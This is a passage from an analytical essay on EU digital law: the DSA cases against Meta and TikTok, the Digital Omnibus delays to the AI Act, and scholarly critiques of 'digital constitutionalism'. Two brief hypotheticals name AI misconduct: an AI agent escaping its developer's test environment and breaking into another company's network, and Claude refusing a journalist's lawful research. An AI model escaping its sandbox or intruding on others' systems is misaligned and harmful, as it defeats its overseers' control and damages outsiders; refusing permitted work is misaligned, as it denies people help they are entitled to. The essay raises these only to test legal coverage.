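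The preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok come closer to carrying out the idea. In October 2025 the Commission announced its provisional view that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users explain themselves or submit evidence. This finding concerns the nurse's right to complain under Article 20. In 2026 the Commission turned to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. It thinks TikTok may have failed to assess and reduce the risk of addiction, particularly among children. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier cite this case in their 2026 article *From a Right-Based Approach to Competitiveness?* to show that the DSA extends well beyond content moderation. In April 2026 the Commission also provisionally found that Meta was doing too little to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram.

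Preliminary findings are accusations. The companies can respond to them and change their services before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The cases against Meta and TikTok had not gone beyond this stage when De Gregorio and Ruschemeier wrote.

It is less clear how far the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply before a model is on the market. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, escapes its developer's test environment and breaks into another company's network. The Commission might want to treat this as a failure to assess and reduce the model's risks under Article 55.

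The Act's research exemptions could be an obstacle. Article 2 excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The developer could argue that this second exemption covers its test, because the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition very well. But a company would find it harder to invoke this exemption for a model it had already released. If the exemption does apply, the Act will not cover some of the harm developers can do to outsiders before they have any customers.

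### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, before most of the Act's high-risk rules had taken effect. The Commission argued that European companies faced too many overlapping rules and that simpler ones would help them grow and innovate. It had promised to cut administrative burdens by 25 per cent for all businesses and 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. It estimated that the package would save businesses €5 billion and public administrations €1 billion by 2029.

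The Commission also had a practical reason to delay the high-risk rules. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and so were the appointments of some national authorities. The Commission presented its amendments as technical changes that would give companies legal certainty and maintain the highest standards of protection. When two commissioners introduced the package, each said three times that it did not compromise fundamental rights.

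*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, objects that the Commission counted savings but not costs and made no full impact assessment. Its best example is the Commission's proposal to stop requiring companies to register a system in a public database when they decide for themselves that it is exempt from the high-risk rules, despite being in a high-risk field. The Commission estimated that this would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total. That is a very small saving compared with the loss of a record that would let outsiders question a company's judgment.

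The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline, according to the Italian law journal MediaLaws. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, now apply from December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and toys apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The fundamental rights impact assessment is one of the delayed rules, so the bank in the earlier example has until December 2027 to prepare for it. The right to an explanation will probably be of little use before then either, since it depends on a system counting as high-risk.

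The amendment also bans AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent, with compliance required by December 2026. Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), welcomes the ban but thinks the delays solve little. She blames the Act's design, including standards meant to suit fields as different as health care and policing, and warns that confusing rules favour companies that can afford lawyers. Her argument weakens the assumption that a stricter rule always protects people better, but it does not show that people are safer while no rule applies.

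The other part of the package, which would change data protection law, had not yet passed; MediaLaws listed a committee vote for 10 November 2026. Its changes may matter more to the theory than the delays to the AI Act, because De Gregorio treats the General Data Protection Regulation as the model for Europe's "third way".

One proposal would narrow the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes and gives the records to a software company. If the company has no reasonable means of identifying the patients, the records would not be personal data for the company, even if it might pass them to someone who could identify the patients. The Commission says it is following a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier reply that the judgment concerned a narrow situation and reaffirmed the Court's older approach, under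 which data can be personal even when no single organisation holds everything needed to identify someone. They also object that the Commission could help decide when coded data stops being personal, which would let an executive body determine the scope of a fundamental right.

Another proposal would let AI developers keep some sensitive information they had collected unintentionally, such as data about health or religion. They would have to try to avoid collecting it and delete any they found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data as long as they prevented it from appearing in the system's output or reaching others. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier ask who would decide what counts as disproportionate. The developer would decide first, so the proposal would add to the delegated power that De Gregorio has criticised since his book.

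### Enforcement first

De Gregorio and Ruschemeier argue that the EU is weakening some safeguards while expanding regulation elsewhere, rather than simply deregulating, and that doing both makes the law harder to apply. The Omnibus does not change the DSA, and the EU has continued to discuss new laws such as a Digital Fairness Act. They also count the cases against X, Meta and TikTok as expansion. These cases are weaker evidence than the plans for new laws, because applying an existing law does not necessarily expand it.

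De Gregorio and Ruschemeier mainly recommend prioritizing enforcement over further rewriting of the rules. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border complaints. Many large technology companies are based in Ireland, so cases have piled up with the Irish regulator. New procedural rules would allow up to 27 months for complex cases, which they consider too slow. The AI Act could add to the problem, because data protection authorities and AI regulators may claim authority over the same system.

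They suggest that regulators consult one another and issue joint guidance, and that the EU give some cross-border cases to a central body. The AI part of the Omnibus, as proposed, would move in this direction by making the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier welcome this but want limits on centralisation, because the Commission is a political body as well as an enforcer.

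Judging by the record so far, their priority makes more sense than another round of amendments. The nurse already has the right to receive reasons and to complain, but the value of those rights depends on whether anyone acts when a platform ignores them. Still, enforcement cannot supply remedies that the laws leave out. More funding would not let a regulator make the dispute body's decision binding or require a private employer to assess how its hiring software affects fundamental rights. Those changes would need new legislation, as would some of the coordination rules that De Gregorio and Ruschemeier propose.

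## What do the critics say, and how well do the defenders answer?

New legislation could fill some of those gaps, but many critics would still object to the theory behind it. Some think it requires too little of technology companies, while others, including the United States government, think European law already requires too much.

### An unclear concept

Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller (2022), in *Digital Constitutionalism: Contradictions of a Loose Concept*, complain that scholars apply the term "digital constitutionalism" to things with little in common. Some use it for documents written in constitutional language, whoever wrote them. Others use it when courts adapt existing rights to new technology, as when Brazil's Supreme Court treated data protection as a fundamental right before the constitution listed it. Still others use it for almost any means of controlling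 platforms. Pereira and Iglesias Keller accept the second use, because constitutions have absorbed new subjects before, such as the environment, but the other two worry them more.

Critics point to the history of the word "constitution." The French Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 held that a society without guaranteed rights and separated powers has no constitution. In the twentieth century, authoritarian regimes adopted written constitutions that did not restrain those in power, which the political scientist Giovanni Sartori called "facade" constitutions. A company's charter of user rights could similarly fail to restrain the company.

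In 2023 the legal scholar Róisín Costello turned this suspicion into a test by listing the minimum requirements of a constitutional order. It must place structural limits on whoever holds power, enforce those limits with binding rules, and respect basic rights such as privacy and free expression. The power-holder's own rules must be clear, announced in advance and not arbitrary, and the people under them must be entitled to insist that the power-holder follows them.

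Suppose a video platform publishes clear rules, applies them consistently and promises to respect free speech. It meets part of Costello's list, but nothing in its own structure stops it from rewriting the rules without asking its users. A user who objects has at most a claim under contract or consumer law. Costello therefore prefers to call such rules "private policy".

Her test works less well against legislation, because the DSA binds platforms from outside and users can rely on it. But a question she asks Suzor also applies to De Gregorio. Legislators have long used constitutional values to frame ordinary statutes, so it is unclear what anyone gains by calling one of them digital constitutionalism.

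Celeste admits that the label covers a great deal. When he asked ChatGPT in 2023 to define it, it gave a definition with ten key elements, but when he rephrased the question, it replied that no standard definition existed. He thinks the variety of meanings reflects a complicated subject, and points out that scholars have never agreed on what a constitution is either.

On company rules, he replies that scholars use constitutionalism as a "lens" and a "litmus test". They compare a platform's practices with the protections states have developed, and the platform may fall short. Calling a change a step towards constitutionalisation doesn't mean the platform has a constitution.

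This is a fair answer to the charge that scholars confuse platforms with states. But a litmus test needs a result that counts as failure, and Celeste does not say which protections a company must have or whether it fails the test if nobody can enforce them. Costello's list would give Celeste a scale for judging companies. Celeste also observes, correctly, that critics made similar objections to earlier theories of constitutionalism beyond the state, but this does not show that the objections are wrong.

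Yilma concedes more, agreeing that the field has no settled core and that most of its documents lack key elements of a constitution. He thinks nobody should expect otherwise, because digital constitutionalism is a "discourse", a long and disjointed debate that urges change but does not bind anyone. Civil society groups wrote more than two-thirds of the Internet bills of rights, mostly to influence laws and policies. One of them, the free-expression organisation Article 19, proposed a "right to hack". Yilma thinks critics who focus on company rules overlook most of this activity.

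Yilma's defence saves the declarations but would exclude most of what De Gregorio writes about. Yilma regards the EU's digital laws as results of the debate, and thinks that scholars who call the laws themselves digital constitutionalism stretch the term too far. A debate also cannot limit a company's power unless someone with authority acts on it. Yilma expects that to happen gradually, and notes that the EU's expert guidelines on AI ethics preceded the AI Act, which refers to them. But he admits that it is hard to prove that a declaration caused a law. Neither he nor Celeste shows that a company's own rules meet Costello's test.

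### Borrowed legitimacy

The name "digital constitutionalism" is imprecise, and Pereira and Iglesias Keller fear that it also makes power look better than it is. People who hear of a "constitutional monarchy", for example, assume that something limits the monarch. Costello thinks users may likewise assume they have protections that a platform never gave them. She supports this claim about users' beliefs with evidence from the companies' language and structures rather than research on users.

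Facebook used such language when it called its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities", and for a few years it let users vote on changes to its rules. In December 2012 it held a vote on changes that included ending these votes. About 670,000 people took part, and 88 per cent opposed the changes. But the result would have bound Facebook only if 30 per cent of its users, roughly 300 million people, had voted, so the company adopted the changes.

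Meta's Oversight Board is a harder case, because it has some real power. Its charter requires Meta to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. In 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Trump but objected to making the suspension indefinite, a penalty Facebook's rules did not contain. Facebook then set a term of two years. The Board made a powerful company answer for departing from its own published rules, which is one of the things Costello asks of a constitutional order.

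In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme. In April the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about any prior assessment of the effects on human rights. The Board could not reverse the changes, because its policy recommendations do not bind Meta. Costello adds that the arrangement helps Meta avoid blame for unpopular rulings and helps the Board avoid blame for the conduct that led to the dispute.

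Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, also publishes a "constitution". The January 2026 version describes the values and priorities that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic explained that it had found no perfect word for the document, and that by "constitution" it meant something close to what "constitutes" Claude, not a rigid legal code.

Parts of Anthropic's constitution for Claude resemble limits on power. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The constitution also takes precedence over Anthropic's more detailed guidelines for the model. But Anthropic wrote the text, can revise it and decides which models it covers.

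If Claude refused to help a journalist with lawful research, or Anthropic closed her account, Claude's constitution would give her no rights that she could enforce against the company. She would have to rely on her contract, consumer law or data protection law. By contrast, a legislature wrote the AI Act, and regulators can penalise a developer that breaks it. Costello requires rules that restrain the power-holder and that others can enforce. Anthropic's document may shape how a product behaves, but it does not meet that requirement.

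Celeste agrees that companies' constitutional language is partly marketing, but replies that scholars use the same language to assess companies, not to legitimise them. This defends the scholars' intentions, but it doesn't stop companies from using the scholars' language to legitimise themselves. Celeste himself notes in his chapter that private companies have taken up the concept, citing a 2019 Facebook report on its plans for the Oversight Board. Whenever scholars call a company's document constitutional, they can reduce this risk by stating who can enforce it against the company, because the word is misleading if nobody can.

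### Economic power

Petros Terzis agrees that technology companies have too much power. In *Against digital constitutionalism* (2024), he argues that the theory misunderstands where this power comes from and would therefore leave it in place.

Terzis first disputes the comparison between users and citizens. De Gregorio describes the relationship between a platform and its users as a kind of social contract, the idea in political philosophy that people agree to be governed on certain terms. Terzis argues that a political settlement comes out of long struggles in which people can fight over the terms, whereas users can only accept or refuse a platform's terms. Companies also profit from the data that users' activity produces, so Terzis thinks users are closer to a source of labour than to a people with a government. In his view, digital constitutionalism therefore mistakes "objects" for "subjects".

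If he is right, constitutional safeguards could make the business model more secure. People can argue about whether a cookie banner complies with data protection law, but not about whether apps should track them at all. They may be able to opt out when OpenAI trains a model on public material, but they had no say in whether it could build a commercial product from that material.

Terzis also rejects the story that digital technology suddenly upset an existing constitutional balance. Corporations have been gaining power across borders since at least the nineteenth century, with the help of corporate and international law. He suspects that digital companies seem exceptional partly because they affect people in rich countries, whereas the harm done by manufacturers fell mainly on people in former colonies.

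Finally, Terzis argues that law helped to build these companies, whereas digital constitutionalists imagine that they grew up without it. In 2008 the European Commission approved Google's purchase of DoubleClick, whose technology placed advertisements on websites. He says this let Google establish its monopoly in delivering advertisements. He adds that the General Data Protection Regulation helped digital advertising to thrive by recognising direct marketing as a possible ground for using personal data.

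The DoubleClick case is good evidence that regulators allowed Google's power to grow, though Google might have become dominant even without the purchase. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its dominance in advertising technology, so law can be used against economic power too. But the Commission used competition law, which De Gregorio considers insufficient for protecting rights, and it acted 17 years after approving the purchase.

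Terzis is less fair to De Gregorio on the absence of law, because De Gregorio already describes, in his account of delegated power, how law helps platforms build power of their own. Terzis has a stronger point when he cites De Gregorio's statement that digital constitutionalism "would not mean intervening in the market". But even that statement is in tension with De Gregorio's suggestion that the EU might regulate the largest platforms somewhat like public utilities.

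Rachel Griffin, another legal scholar, shares much of this criticism but keeps the term. She objects that the field has no clear political orientation and proposes a left-wing version that would limit corporate power. She warns that better procedures may make unequal power look legitimate and protect it from democratic control if nobody challenges the structure of the digital economy.

Neither Celeste nor Yilma fully answers Terzis. Celeste's counter-critique does not address Terzis's argument. Yilma discusses it, but says he is offering nuance rather than a response. His main objection is that Terzis relies on De Gregorio's broad version of the concept, and this objection does not address Terzis's argument about business models.

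Celeste does answer a similar complaint from Angelo Golia, a scholar of societal constitutionalism, who says that constitutional law was never in balance before the internet and merely hid the imbalance. Celeste replies that by "equilibrium" he means that legal norms addressed the problems of their time, whether or not they solved them. This makes his claim easier to defend but weaker, because if norms can be in equilibrium while corporations go on abusing people, restoring the equilibrium may not help those people much.

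Yilma argues more directly with the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, who accuses the field of "procedural fetishism". She thinks it relies too heavily on transparency, due process and voluntary standards, and she wants binding law, including an international treaty. Yilma replies that a United Nations working group has been trying to draft a treaty on business and human rights since 2014 without finishing it, so non-binding texts are a more realistic start. This is a good argument against waiting for a treaty, but it doesn't answer Zalnieriute's complaint about procedure, because a binding law can also give people a fair hearing without changing companies' business models.

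Golia wrote before Terzis but offers the best material for answering him. He starts from *Lloyd v Google*, a 2021 case in which the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of more than four million people whose data Google had allegedly used without consent. The Court held that they could not recover compensation merely for losing control of their data. Each person would have to show how Google had used their data and what damage or distress this had caused. Golia concludes that individual rights work poorly when a company does a small amount of harm to each of millions of people.

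He would change the companies' incentives and internal structure instead. He proposes a progressive tax on the number of a service's active users or the amount of data it processes, whether or not it makes a profit. He would also require large digital companies to share decisions with representatives of interests such as labour, health, the press and the environment. Finally, he would use legal duties or tax breaks to get companies to negotiate agreements, including on how to share profits, with groups such as artists, journalists and local communities.

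A tax on data would give a company a reason to collect less of it, which a right of appeal does not. A tax on user numbers alone would not change how the company treats the users it keeps. Shared decision-making comes closer to what Terzis wants, a say in how companies design their products, although he expects companies to refuse it. German law shows that legislators can overcome such resistance. Since 1976 it has given employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. The EU would find it much harder to impose such a board on Meta or Google because they are American companies.

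Golia's proposals show that a theory of digital constitutionalism can address profit and ownership, so Terzis goes too far if he means that no such theory could. But neither the DSA nor the AI Act contains anything like these proposals, so his objection holds against the version that European legislators have adopted.

### Too much restraint

Other critics worry that constitutional values already reach too far into private business. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023), discussing Costello's article, doubts that public lawyers have any particular right to insist that cyberspace adopt their norms.

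The practical danger is that governments may use platforms' duty to protect rights as a way to influence speech they could not ban. Suppose thousands of people share a misleading but lawful post about a vaccine. A very large platform risks a heavy fine if it does too little about threats to public health, so it has a good reason to rank the post so low that few people see it, even though no parliament or court has decided that people shouldn't see it.

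Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, gave these critics their best example. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton published a letter reminding Musk of his duties under the DSA and warning him about the spread of harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with its president or his fellow commissioners. But a platform that receives such a letter cannot easily tell whether it is a commissioner's personal view or a threat.

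American objections grew sharper in 2025. In July, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee published a report calling the DSA a foreign censorship threat. The committee argued that because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, European pressure can limit what Americans say and read. It repeated the charge in a second report in February 2026.

After the Commission fined X in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month the State Department barred Breton from the United States, along with four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Barring private campaigners is hard to reconcile with defending free speech, but that inconsistency does not make the argument about the DSA wrong.

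Companies also have freedoms. The EU Charter protects their freedom to conduct a business, and American law protects some of their choices about what a feed shows. Every audit, risk assessment and appeals system costs money and narrows the owner's choices. De Gregorio accepts these freedoms, but would balance them against users' rights once a company has enough power over other people. He gives no clear test for how much power is enough. The DSA's user threshold is predictable, but it measures a service's size, not its power over any particular user.

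The Commission rejects the charge of censorship. It says the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws and does not require platforms to remove lawful posts. It also says the law covers services offered in the EU and protects free expression by letting users challenge a platform's decisions.

This answer is strong where the DSA regulates procedure. A duty to explain deletions does not determine which posts a platform must delete, and it helps users whatever their politics. The German court that ruled against Facebook made the same distinction between procedure and content.

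The answer is weaker for the duties to reduce risks. A platform can keep the vaccine post out of most feeds even if the Commission never asks for its removal. The DSA lists harm to free expression among the risks, so a platform that suppresses lawful debate could itself break the law. The fine against X did not test this. If the Commission fines a platform for failing to reduce a risk, the company can ask the EU's courts whether the Commission demanded too much. But a public warning like Breton's, or a private meeting, usually leaves no formal decision for a court to review, and the Commission's answer does not address such pressure.
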